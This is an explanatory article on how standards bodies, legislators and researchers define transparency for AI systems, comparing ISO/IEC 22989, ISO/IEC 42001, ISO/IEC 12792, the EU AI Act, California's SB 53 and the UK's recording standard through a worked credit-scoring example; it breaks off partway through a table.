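# How transparency is defined for AI systems in standards and governance

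## What transparency means for AI, and who writes the definitions

In the broadest sense, transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people with a stake in an AI system can get information about the system, its inner workings or the organisation behind it. Standards bodies, legislators and researchers all call for transparency but define it differently, so a company can fully meet one definition and fail another.

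A refused loan illustrates the differences. A vendor builds a credit-scoring system from the records of past borrowers and supplies it to a bank. The bank enters an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, the system returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank turns her down. The applicant, the loan officer who reads the score and the regulator who supervises the bank are all stakeholders, the standards writers' term for any person or body that affects an AI system or is affected by it.

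### The organisation, the system and the model

Suppose the applicant wants to know why the bank lets software judge loan requests, who set the cut-off, and whether any employee looks at refusals. These questions concern the bank's organisational transparency. An organisation is transparent in this sense if it communicates its relevant activities and decisions to those with a stake in them. The vendor is also an organisation, and it may be secretive even if the bank is open.

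She may care more about what the vendor designed the product to do, whose records went into it, and how often it scores a reliable borrower too low. System transparency is the property of an AI system that appropriate information about it is available to those with a stake in it. The vendor holds most of that information and has no dealings with the applicant, so the information can easily reach the bank but not her.

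Model-level transparency is the degree to which a person can understand how the trained model works. The model is only part of the AI system. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international vocabulary standard, defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs" for objectives that humans set, and a model as a mathematical or other logical representation of something. In the bank's case, the model is the calculation that turns the applicant's details into a number. The system also includes the software that collects those details and the screen on which the loan officer reads the score. If the calculation is a short table of points, the loan officer can redo the sum by hand, which researchers call simulatability. Nobody can do that with a neural network of several million parameters, even if the vendor publishes extensive documentation.

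One kind of transparency therefore guarantees little about the others. A points table may be easy to understand, but it doesn't help the applicant if the vendor shows it to nobody. A bank can publish minutes, policies and the name of the responsible manager and still use a model that none of its staff understand. Partly for this reason, ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for organisations and systems.

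### Explainability, interpretability, traceability and disclosure

Disclosure is handing information over. The bank discloses something when it tells the applicant that software produced her score, whether or not she can use that information. Explainability is the capacity to give people the factors behind a system's result in a form they understand. The bank might tell the applicant that her debts were high for her income and that she had missed two payments. Interpretability, as researchers mostly use the word, is close to model-level transparency. It means that a person can follow the model's own workings without a separate explanation. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a system was built and how it reached a result. If the applicant complains a year later, the bank and the vendor can find the version of the model that scored her and the figures it used.

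Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* that writers frequently use "explainability" and "traceability" interchangeably. In the refused applicant's case, this would be a serious mistake, because a bank may keep perfect logs and still be unable to tell her anything she understands, or it may send her a clear letter of reasons without having kept any record that could be used to check them.

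Even careful definitions of transparency divide it differently. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, written by an expert group, instead divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. A vendor's technical file for a safety inspector can contribute to transparency under either definition, but it doesn't contribute to explainability under the IEEE draft because non-experts could not understand it.

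### Wide agreement on a word

The loose vocabulary matters because transparency is the most popular principle in AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI and sorted their contents by theme. Transparency appeared in 73 of them. Justice and fairness came next with 68, then non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility with 60 each, and privacy with 47.

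Some of that apparent consensus comes from how the documents were counted. Jobin and colleagues counted eight terms as transparency, including explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A demand that companies merely disclose their use of AI would count the same as a demand that they publish source code, and both appear in the collection. Other demands covered the use of data, the evidence for using AI at all, the system's limitations, who is responsible for it, and how much money was invested in it. Issuers also had different reasons for wanting transparency. Most saw it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, others wanted it for legal reasons or to build trust, and a few connected it with democracy.

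Writers tended to propose remedies that suited their own interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. For the bank in the example, an audit would roughly mean letting an inspector in, and a technical solution would mean buying an explanation tool.

Jobin and colleagues take up the suggestion that transparency is "proethical", meaning a condition that helps or hinders other ethical principles, rather than strictly a principle itself. The applicant wants information so that she can correct an error or find out whether the bank discriminated against her. If this view is right, it partly explains why transparency tops the list, since people who disagree about what fairness requires can agree that they would need the facts first. It also means that a definition can look complete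 and still leave out the facts the applicant needs.

The survey predates the EU's AI Act and most technical standards on AI, but the meaning of transparency had still not settled when Genovesi and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000, a standard on ethical design. At least two of the researchers judged whether each document distinctly adopted a given notion of transparency, answering "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a larger group settled disagreements. Almost all the documents contained transparency requirements, but they differed over which information to provide and to whom, and the wording was often vague. This was a pilot study of a small, hand-picked set, so its results are weak evidence about AI documents in general, but a European vendor or bank would plausibly consult these texts.

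Definitions of an AI system's life cycle differ on where it ends. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a life cycle that stops at operation and monitoring, while ISO/IEC 22989 and IEEE 7000 continue to retirement. If a transparency duty covers "the life cycle", the choice of definition determines whether anyone must document what became of the applicant's data when the bank scraps its scoring system.

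### Who writes the definitions, and with what force

A guideline is advice or a statement of principle, and ignoring it carries no legal penalty of its own. Anyone can issue one. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, private companies wrote 19, government agencies wrote 18, and the rest came from universities, international organisations, professional societies and others. Issuers addressed 24 of the 84 to their own members or staff. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one independently. Jobin and colleagues report a suspicion that companies use such documents to head off regulation.

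Committees of experts develop voluntary standards through a formal procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national member bodies, and their joint subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 22989. Its definitions spread because other committees can build on them. IEEE runs its own process and has produced a series of standards on ethical concerns, including IEEE 7001 on transparency.

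Some standards offer guidance, and others set requirements that a product must meet to be called compliant. *IEEE P7001* places its draft in the second group. The word "requirement" is slightly misleading, since a vendor can ignore the standard altogether. If the bank writes the standard into its purchase contract, the vendor has a duty to the bank to comply, but still has no such duty to the applicant.

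Laws bind organisations whether or not they have agreed to them, and the main one for AI in the EU is the AI Act, which assigns duties by role. The provider, here the vendor, develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, here the bank, uses it under its own authority. Annex III of the Act classes scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research note updated in October 2026, says the rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027. An amending law of 8 July 2026 delayed the rules to that date (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

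Legislators' definitions of AI can differ from those of standards bodies. *Article 3*, the European Commission's text of the Act's definitions, requires an AI system to *infer* from its input how to generate outputs, and allows its objectives to be explicit or implicit. ISO/IEC 22989's main definition does not require inference and refers to human-defined objectives. A points table that a bank employee wrote by hand fits the ISO/IEC definition better than the Act's. Whether a tool counts as an AI system, and so whether the question of AI transparency arises, can therefore depend on which definition is used.

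A harmonised standard is a European standard made at the European Commission's request. Following it is optional, but under Article 40 of the Act, in the copy at *AI Act Documents*, a high-risk system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, once the standard's reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not comply. Codes of practice, another voluntary tool for some of the Act's duties, do not have this effect. Neither does a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and requested a new European standard.

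JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Under the remit given in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee also considers international standards for adoption, including those of SC 42. An ISO/IEC definition can therefore end up in a European text. Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before publishing a reference to it. The Commission's request covers ten areas and lists transparency and information for users separately from record-keeping through logs, so much of what other authors call traceability falls outside the transparency standard.

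European Parliament Research reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for this work in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that their boards adopted that October. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, there would be no final vote, and comments from the enquiry would be held for the standard's next version. This is faster, but it disadvantages anyone who objects to a definition, because the first version could acquire legal effect before the objection is resolved.

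So far one standard, EN 18286 on the provider's quality management, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. The harmonised standard on transparency was still in development in late October, so the vendor cannot yet rely on it.

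The standards bodies themselves face demands for organisational transparency. A document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, describes a complainant who met the Commission in January 2025 with questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

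Whatever the source of a requirement, someone has to check that a product or organisation meets it. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets specified requirements. The maker, a customer or an independent body may carry it out. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against criteria. An audit criterion is a requirement the auditor checks, such as that the bank tells refused applicants about the use of AI. Audit evidence is the information the auditor uses to check it, such as copies of the letters, a trial application or an interview with the loan officer.

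### What a definition has to settle

A definition of transparency has to specify what the information is about. For example, a requirement that a bank be transparent about its credit scoring could refer to the bank's policy, the vendor's product or the calculation that product performs, and the bank will probably choose whichever is easiest to describe.

The audience matters as much. *IEEE P7001* gives the example of a robot whose user does not need the understanding that a repair engineer needs, but may need explanations of things the engineer finds obvious. In the loan case, the regulator might want error rates for different groups of borrowers, while the applicant wants to know about the decision on her own loan. If a definition refers to "relevant stakeholders" without naming them, the bank can choose who they are.

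Many disclosures fail because of their form. The vendor could give the applicant every parameter of the model without helping her understand the decision. Two plain sentences about her debts might be enough for her to challenge an error, though they would be of little use to an engineer looking for a fault.

A specific promise also gives an auditor something to look for, which a promise merely to be "transparent" does not. If the vendor promises that the bank will receive the error rate for borrowers under 25 before the system goes live, the auditor can ask for the document, check its date, and recalculate the figure.

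## Transparency of the organisation and transparency of the system

ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for organisations (entry 3.5.14) and for systems (entry 3.5.15). *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a table in which experts from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 compared terms across the subcommittee's standards, reproduces both entries with their notes.

Under the first definition, an organisation is transparent if "appropriate activities and decisions are communicated to relevant stakeholders" in a "comprehensive, accessible and understandable" way. According to a note, inappropriate communication can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements.

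Under the second definition, a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". One note repeats the caution about security, privacy and confidentiality. The other gives examples of this information, including the system's performance and limitations, its components, its design goals and assumptions, the sources of its data, and the rules for labelling that data.

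ISO/IEC's technical specification *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) also has two entries for transparency. Its introduction gives a reason for such pairs: as technology grows more complex, suppliers need to communicate the trustworthiness of both their products and their own organisations. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on software testing, has only one definition: the "level of accessibility to the algorithm" and the data that a system uses. This definition is narrower, but it makes transparency a matter of degree. Under the 2022 definitions, a system is either transparent or not, so they give no way to rank two banks by transparency.

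Summaries of the standard sometimes leave out its definition of transparency for organisations. *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, a page from the AI governance software company Holistic AI, lists the standard's key definitions but defines transparency only for systems. A compliance officer who relied on it could conclude that only the vendor is responsible for transparency.

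No amendment has yet changed either entry. ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft amendment on generative AI to a vote between 25 August and 17 November 2025. The draft adds terms such as "foundation model" and "large language model", but does not change clause 3.5, which contains the transparency definitions, or clause 5.15.8, which discusses AI transparency at greater length. It also defines "AI model" for the first time, as a model used in an AI system, but does not define transparency for models. ISO/IEC scheduled publication for 17 March 2027. It began work on a second amendment on 26 October 2025, so the wording could still change.

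### What the wording leaves open

Neither definition specifies who decides what is "appropriate". The note on systems helps a little, but it only gives examples of what the information *can* include. If the vendor hands over its design goals and a diagram of the components but leaves out the error rates, a critic can point to the words "performance" and "limitations" in the note, but not to a requirement. ISO/IEC 12792, a later standard, has a much fuller list for systems. The organisational definition has no examples, so it leaves open whether the bank's choice of vendor, its cut-off score or the number of refusals its staff overturn would be appropriate to communicate.

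As Holistic AI quotes the standard, "stakeholder" includes anyone who may "perceive itself to be affected", such as a man who wrongly suspects that the bank scored him. The word "relevant" narrows this group, but the standard gives no test for relevance. ISO/IEC does sort stakeholders into roles, including AI providers, AI customers, AI subjects and relevant authorities, which in the loan case are roughly the vendor, the bank, the applicant and the regulator. But the definitions don't specify which information goes to which role.

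"Communicated" requires the bank to get information across to somebody, while "made available" only requires the vendor to put it where somebody could find it, such as in a manual on a customer portal. The requirement to be understandable also applies only to organisations. A system could therefore meet its own definition with a manual that no loan officer can follow, unless "appropriate" is taken to include being understandable.

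ISO/IEC 22989 deals with intelligibility under explainability, but only for the factors behind a system's results. A warning that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants is not one of those factors. None of the three definitions clearly requires the vendor to put that warning in words the bank's staff can understand.

Medical regulators chose a stricter wording. *Transparency for machine learning enabled medical devices*, a set of guiding principles on the UK government's website, defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is "clearly communicated to relevant audiences". A vendor that only posted the manual on a portal would have trouble meeting this definition. The information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. Under these principles, explainability is one aspect of transparency.

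The notes on security, privacy and confidentiality are useful in lending. The vendor should not publish past borrowers' repayment histories, and if it published every weight in the model, fraudsters could tailor their applications to it. Confidentiality is the hardest of the three for outsiders to judge, because the vendor decides what to call a trade secret and benefits from that decision. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026), a study of how public bodies impede access to information, accepts national security, privacy and commercial confidentiality as legitimate reasons to withhold government information. It adds that governments may be reluctant to release information even when the law requires it. An outsider who receives nothing can't tell whether the reason is legitimate confidentiality or reluctance. The notes would be more useful if ISO/IEC asked organisations to disclose that they had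 withheld something and explain why.

### Each without the other

The bank could be transparent as an organisation by publishing its AI policy, naming the manager responsible for lending software, announcing every change to the cut-off and reporting how many refusals its staff overturn. It would still be unable to tell a regulator how often the score underrates reliable borrowers under 25, or whose records the vendor used to train the scoring system, if the vendor had given it only a sales brochure and the contract let the vendor keep the rest secret.

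The organisational definition doesn't rule this out, because the bank has communicated its activities and decisions. The bank could even announce that it has bought a product it can't describe and still meet the definition.

The word "decisions" can fairly be read to include what a decision rested on. On that reading, the bank is not transparent about refusing someone if it can't say what the refusal rested on, but the bank would have to communicate something it doesn't know. *Shadows of Transparency* uses the term "internal transparency" for an organisation's ability to know what information exists, where it is and how to retrieve and interpret it. The bank lacks internal transparency about the score, and better letters to applicants would not provide it.

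In the opposite case, the vendor publishes everything in ISO/IEC's note, including error rates by age group, but the bank says nothing about how it uses the scores. It doesn't disclose the cut-off, that it raised the cut-off in March, or that it also uses the scores to decide which existing customers lose their overdrafts. Loan officers are officially allowed to override a score, but none ever has. The applicant can look up how often the system misjudges people her age, but she can't find out whether it played any part in her refusal.

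The border between the two kinds of transparency is not fixed. If the vendor built the cut-off into the software, it is one of the system's design choices, which ISO/IEC's note lists as information about the system. If a loan officer compares the score with a number on a memo, the cut-off is the bank's decision. The number and its effect on the applicant could be the same in both cases. A bank that wanted to say little could describe the cut-off as part of the product and refer questions to the vendor, who might reply that customers choose their own settings.

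Other sources draw this distinction differently. *Machine learning transparency*, from the documentation of the PyKale machine-learning library, divides information into "system logic information", about the inner workings, and "process information", about design, development and deployment. It puts performance assessments under process information, whereas ISO/IEC counts performance as information about the system. NTIA's *Information flow*, from a US government agency's work on AI accountability, uses "transparency" only for communicating what the system did. It places information about governance under the wider heading of information flow, so the bank's published policies would not count as transparency.

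*Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a study of AI systems that extract knowledge from a company's internal documents, separates system transparency from "procedural transparency", which covers how a system operates in context and how the organisation has embedded it. Procedural transparency is the closest match to what the second bank conceals. A further category covers the outcomes of using the system over time. ISO/IEC's two definitions don't treat either category separately, though both can fit under the organisation's "activities".

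The applicant's question about why the bank refused her concerns both the organisation and the system. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue that transparency is a relation between a system and the questions that people in a particular role may legitimately ask, rather than a property of the system. An applicant's questions come from her rights, and an auditor's from the auditor's duties. On this account, a system is transparent to people in a role to the degree that its structure can settle their questions.

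Brännström and colleagues formalise this by modelling a decision process as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it. An analyst first checks whether the network contains an answer, then whether the answer survives when the provider's system and the deployer's process become one network, and finally whether the person asking has access to the part that holds it. Suppose the vendor's system turns the applicant's income, debts and history into one number and sends the bank only that. The bank's part of the network then has no path from her refusal back to her debts. She would get no answer even if the vendor had documented the model perfectly and the bank had published all its policies.

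This is why a finding on one side of the contract doesn't carry over to the other. The vendor may show that its scores are accurate, but a loan decision also depends on the cut-off, the override policy and the details the bank entered. Brännström and colleagues adopt the term "framing trap" for the mistake of judging a whole process by one of its components. In their view, existing assessment tools, such as the European Commission's self-assessment list, tend to cover one side at a time.

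They tried the method on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt, working with an external auditor and building the model of the process from interviews and participatory design. This one case shows that the analysis is feasible, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well in a bank whose vendor refuses to cooperate. ISO/IEC's organisational definition requires that the person asking could understand the answer. The method deliberately leaves this out, so a bank could pass its test and still not meet the ISO/IEC definition.

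### A certificate for the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main standard for certifying how an organisation handles AI. It specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the areas the standard addresses, from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and continual improvement. Organisations that provide AI and those that use it can both apply the standard, so the vendor and the bank could each hold a certificate.

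Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls, or measures for managing risk. Four of them, in group A.8, concern information for interested parties:

- Control A.8.2 has the organisation work out what information the system's users need and provide it.
- A.8.3 calls for a way in which interested parties can report adverse impacts.
- Under A.8.4 the organisation documents a plan for telling users about incidents.
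- A.8.5 has it determine and document its obligations to report information about the system to interested parties.

These controls give the applicant less than the group's title suggests. The users of the scoring system are the bank's loan officers, so A.8.2 and A.8.4 mostly serve them. As an interested party, the applicant gets a channel for complaints under A.8.3, but A.8.5 only requires the bank to establish what it is already obliged to tell her. If no law or contract gives her a right to an explanation, the bank can satisfy the control by recording that fact.

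The bank may also leave controls out. An organisation that seeks certification lists the controls it has chosen, and justifies any exclusions, in a statement of applicability. It also sets the scope of its management system, which might cover the fraud department but not lending. Anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for the scope and the statement, because the certificate alone doesn't show whether the scoring system was in scope.

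The certificate covers the management system, not the score. An auditor may have confirmed that the vendor has a procedure for testing models and keeps the results. That doesn't establish that this model is accurate, that its documentation is complete, or that anyone outside the vendor has seen the documentation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the standard requires organisations to document the type of algorithm and how they trained, evaluated and refined the model. System transparency depends on such documentation, but the vendor can keep it private.

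A certificate is still useful to the bank because the audit gives some assurance that records of its models exist, and an organisation can't be transparent about models it has no record of. But the certificate is only weakly linked to any information the applicant might receive.

### Published safety frameworks: California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a list instead of the word "appropriate". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates, in the previous year.

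A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover topics including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and its internal governance. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. These are all activities and decisions of an organisation, so this part of the law concerns organisational transparency in ISO/IEC's sense, except that here disclosure is a legal requirement.

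Another duty is closer to system transparency. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Starting in 2027, the Office is to publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The legislature has in effect decided who the relevant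 stakeholders are for each document, while ISO/IEC leaves that decision to the organisation.

SB 53 also handles secrecy better than ISO/IEC's notes do. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was genuine. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

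None of this would help the loan applicant. A credit-scoring model needs far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the vendor had built its product on a frontier developer's model, the developer's published framework would cover risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but it would not have to mention lending. A company can therefore comply with a transparency law without disclosing anything about how its model treats borrowers.

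### Records of public tools: the UK standard

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a template about an individual algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed record on its website. The standard does not cover private banks, so in this version of the example a government department scores people who apply for an emergency loan.

The standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024 under government policy, not statute. The requirement also covers arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. A tool is in scope if it significantly influences a decision with public effect or interacts directly with the public. The department's loan score would meet the first condition. There are exemptions for sensitive cases, such as those involving national security.

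Records have two tiers. Tier 1 is a short description for general readers of what the tool does and why the body uses it, with a contact address. Tier 2 covers in more detail the tool's owner and supplier, its purpose, how it fits into the decision and what part people play, its technical specification and data, and the risks, safeguards and impact assessments.

This template is better for combining the two kinds of transparency. Its entries on the supplier, the model and the data describe the system, while those on the responsible team, the reasons for using the tool and the role of staff describe the organisation's activities and decisions. A single record can therefore include both the vendor's error rates and the department's policy on overrides, the facts that the two imaginary banks left out. The record still describes the tool only in general, so an applicant can learn from it that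 staff review every refusal, but not how they assessed hers.

A template informs people only if departments fill it in. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that 33 records had been published as of that January, about a year after the government announced the mandate. Departments have published more since. A count is hard to interpret without a list of the tools in use, because a missing record might mean that a department has no such tool, that the tool is exempt or that nobody has written it up.

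### How well the distinction sorts real measures

The distinction is harder to apply to real transparency measures than to the two imaginary banks. A recent training framework, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), offers a portfolio of 119 measures for putting ethical requirements into practice and tags each as organisational, technical or both. Of the eleven transparency measures, seven are tagged organisational, two technical and two both. The table compares these tags with a second classification, based on whether the information would concern the organisation or the system in ISO/IEC's sense.

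| Measure, in brief | Tag | What the information concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 67: tell stakeholders the system's purpose and scope | Organisational | System |
| 68: tell them how it may affect people | Organisational | System |
| 69: watch for departures from the purpose and report them | Both | Both |
| 70: tell users that AI monitors or controls their interaction | Organisational | Organisation |
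| 71: make the system's capabilities and limits accessible | Organisational | System |
| 72: suit channels and formats to the audience | Organisational | Either |
| 73: add safeguards against manipulation | Technical | Neither |
| 74: foster a culture that looks beyond user information | Organisational | Neither |
| 75: explain the main factors behind an output | Technical | System |
| 76: check whether users understood | Both | Either |
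| 77: explain AI-supported decisions well enough to contest | Organisational | Organisation |

The second sorting involves judgement, and another reader might classify a row or two differently. But only two of the seven measures tagged organisational clearly concern the organisation, while three concern the system. Measure 71 is tagged organisational even though it nearly paraphrases ISO/IEC's definition of system transparency.

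The tags are not wrong, because the portfolio sorts by the kind of work needed to provide information, while ISO/IEC sorts by the subject of the information. For Prégent and Grinbaum, technical measures focus on the design of a model or system, and organisational measures focus on the practices and policies around it. Making a system's limits accessible mostly means writing and distributing a document, which is organisational work even though the document describes software.

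The portfolio's own distinction between technical and organisational measures is also inconsistent. It classes periodic reminders that users are interacting with an AI system as technical, notices that AI monitors or controls the interaction as organisational, and notices that the system's outputs are meant to influence users as both. There may be reasons for this, since a programmer can build a recurring notice into the interface, but a bank could deliver all three notices on the same screen.

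A few odd tags shouldn't count heavily against the portfolio, because Prégent and Grinbaum present it as an aid to thinking and stress that the link between a measure and an ethical requirement isn't fixed. They piloted the framework in eleven training sessions but didn't quantitatively measure what participants learned, and they report no test of whether different people would assign the same tags. The portfolio is therefore evidence of how two specialists and their partners divide the work, but it doesn't show how reliably other people could do so.

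The practical difficulty for the bank is that its refusal letter falls under two measures. Measure 75, which is technical, calls for the main factors behind the score, and Measure 77, which is organisational, calls for enough information for the applicant to contest the decision. The vendor's engineers have to extract the factors, and the bank's lending staff have to state the cut-off, the loan officer's role and how to appeal. If the bank assigns the letter to only one group, the applicant will probably receive only part of the information she needs.

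## Transparency as a list of information to disclose: ISO/IEC 12792

ISO/IEC 22989 leaves open which information about a system is "appropriate". A later standard, ISO/IEC 12792, lists what an organisation could disclose. It was published on 11 November 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. Each item on the list is an information element, such as the system's intended purpose or the origin of its training data. The 45-page standard costs 181 Swiss francs, so few refused applicants will read it to learn what a vendor could disclose.

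The European standards body CEN approved the text without changes and made it a European standard the same month. According to the notice in the European edition, national standards bodies had until May 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a vendor that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 12792 defines transparency as the property of a system "that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Clause 5.4 repeats the weaker wording of ISO/IEC 22989, which only requires someone to make appropriate information available. A vendor whose manual sits unread on a customer portal has met the second definition but not the first. The weaker wording is more likely to be the formal definition, because the clause on terms has 16 entries but none for transparency, and it adopts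 the terms of ISO/IEC 22989 for everything else.

The introduction gives two examples of how transparency helps. A customer can judge whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor can assess whether the system conforms to requirements. In the loan case, the customer is the bank, and the auditor is the one auditing the bank. The applicant is covered only by the broader list of stakeholders, "customers, users, society and regulators".

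### The dispute over "faithful" and "truthful"

The definition could have been more demanding. In January 2023 the AI Standards Hub, a UK forum on AI standards, held a workshop in London on early drafts of ISO/IEC 12792 and of a companion document on explainability. The workshop had 21 participants from companies, government and regulators, civil society and academia, according to AI Standards Hub's *Event review*. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were helping to develop the standards, guided the discussion.

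In AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, the group proposed defining transparency as the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable" information about relevant aspects of a system. These could include its life cycle, how it operates and its impact on the people it is used on.

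ISO/IEC 22989 already uses the last three adjectives, but only for organisations. The workshop's proposal applied them to systems, so a manual that no loan officer can follow would not have counted as transparency. The participants noticed a drawback, since a full disclosure may contain too much detail to be meaningful or understandable. If the vendor gave a regulator's engineers its entire source code, that might not count as transparency under the proposed definition, even though the engineers could find the code more useful than a readable summary.

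Participants also considered "truthful" but preferred "faithful". In the online discussion that followed, one commenter asked for the reasons to be documented and suggested using both words. The commenter argued that "truthful" is more demanding because it means bringing out the facts, whereas "faithful" only means representing something honestly. Another commenter wanted "trustworthy", which the first rejected because honesty and fidelity are only some of the things that inspire trust. Smith changed the text to "truthful" for the time being and added a note about the debate.

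This matters to the bank. Suppose the vendor's test finds that the system underrates 4% of reliable borrowers under 25, and the vendor copies that figure from its test report into the documentation. If the test left out people with short credit histories and the real rate is 9%, the documentation is faithful to the vendor's records but isn't true. An auditor could check whether it is faithful by comparing it with the test report, but would have to repeat the test with better data to check whether it is true.

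The AI Standards Hub planned to send the final wording to the ISO/IEC working group, but the published definition includes neither "truthful" nor any of the workshop's five adjectives. ISO/IEC's draft *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024) already had the introduction's current wording. A critic of the vendor could argue that a false error rate is never "relevant" or "appropriate" information, but wouldn't need that argument if the definition included "truthful".

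### The four levels

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts its information elements into four levels, each with its own clause.

The context level (clause 7) covers the system's surroundings. Its societal part has headings for labour practices and consumer needs, and its environmental part covers topics such as energy use. The standard defines the term power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a data centre consumes divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes. A value of 1.5 means that for every unit of energy the computers use, the data centre uses another half unit for cooling and other overheads.

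Clause 8, on the system level, begins with basic information and the organisation's processes, including governance and risk management. It then covers the system's intended purposes, capabilities, functional limitations, and recommended and precluded uses. The technical headings that follow include expected inputs and outputs, logging, human factors and configuration management. The clause ends with access to internal elements, such as source code, and quality and performance. This last heading includes validation, measurements taken while the system runs, and comparison with alternative systems.

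The model level (clause 9) concerns the calculation inside the system. Its headings include:

- the features, or measurable properties, that the model uses, such as debts as a share of income
- the algorithm and the procedure for building the model
- the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training
- the computing hardware and computational costs
- functional correctness, or how far the model's results are right.

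One heading covers models in "evolutive" systems, whose behaviour can change without any explicit action by the developer. If the credit-scoring system kept learning from new repayments, it could reject an applicant in May whom it would have accepted in April, without anyone at the vendor changing anything.

This level doesn't guarantee model-level transparency, despite its name, because a vendor could fill in every heading for a neural network whose workings nobody can understand.

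The dataset level (clause 10) covers where the data came from, its properties, its biases and limitations, how it was prepared and who maintains it. ISO/IEC 12792 treats datasets separately because several systems can use the same one.

The standard is also modular, so one system's documentation can refer to another's. ISO/IEC gives the example of a developer that releases a general-purpose model as open source. The developer documents the model and its recommended and precluded uses. A company that builds the model into a larger system then writes its own system-level documentation, refers to the developer's model-level documentation, and adds a section for any model of its own. The company can drop the developer's list of uses if it considers the list irrelevant to the new system.

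Suppose the credit-scoring vendor uses an open language model to read payslips, and the model's developer advises against using it on handwritten documents. That warning is relevant if some applicants send handwritten payslips. But the vendor decides what is relevant, and if it left the warning out, the bank would not find it in the vendor's documentation or in the model-level section that the documentation refers to.

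### A disclosure list for the credit-scoring system

The table takes two headings from each level and shows what the vendor or the bank might write under them. The entries are invented.

| Level and element | Possible entry | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Context: labour practices | Bank: "Loan officers see the score before deciding. We do not use their override rate in appraisals." | Loan officers and their union |
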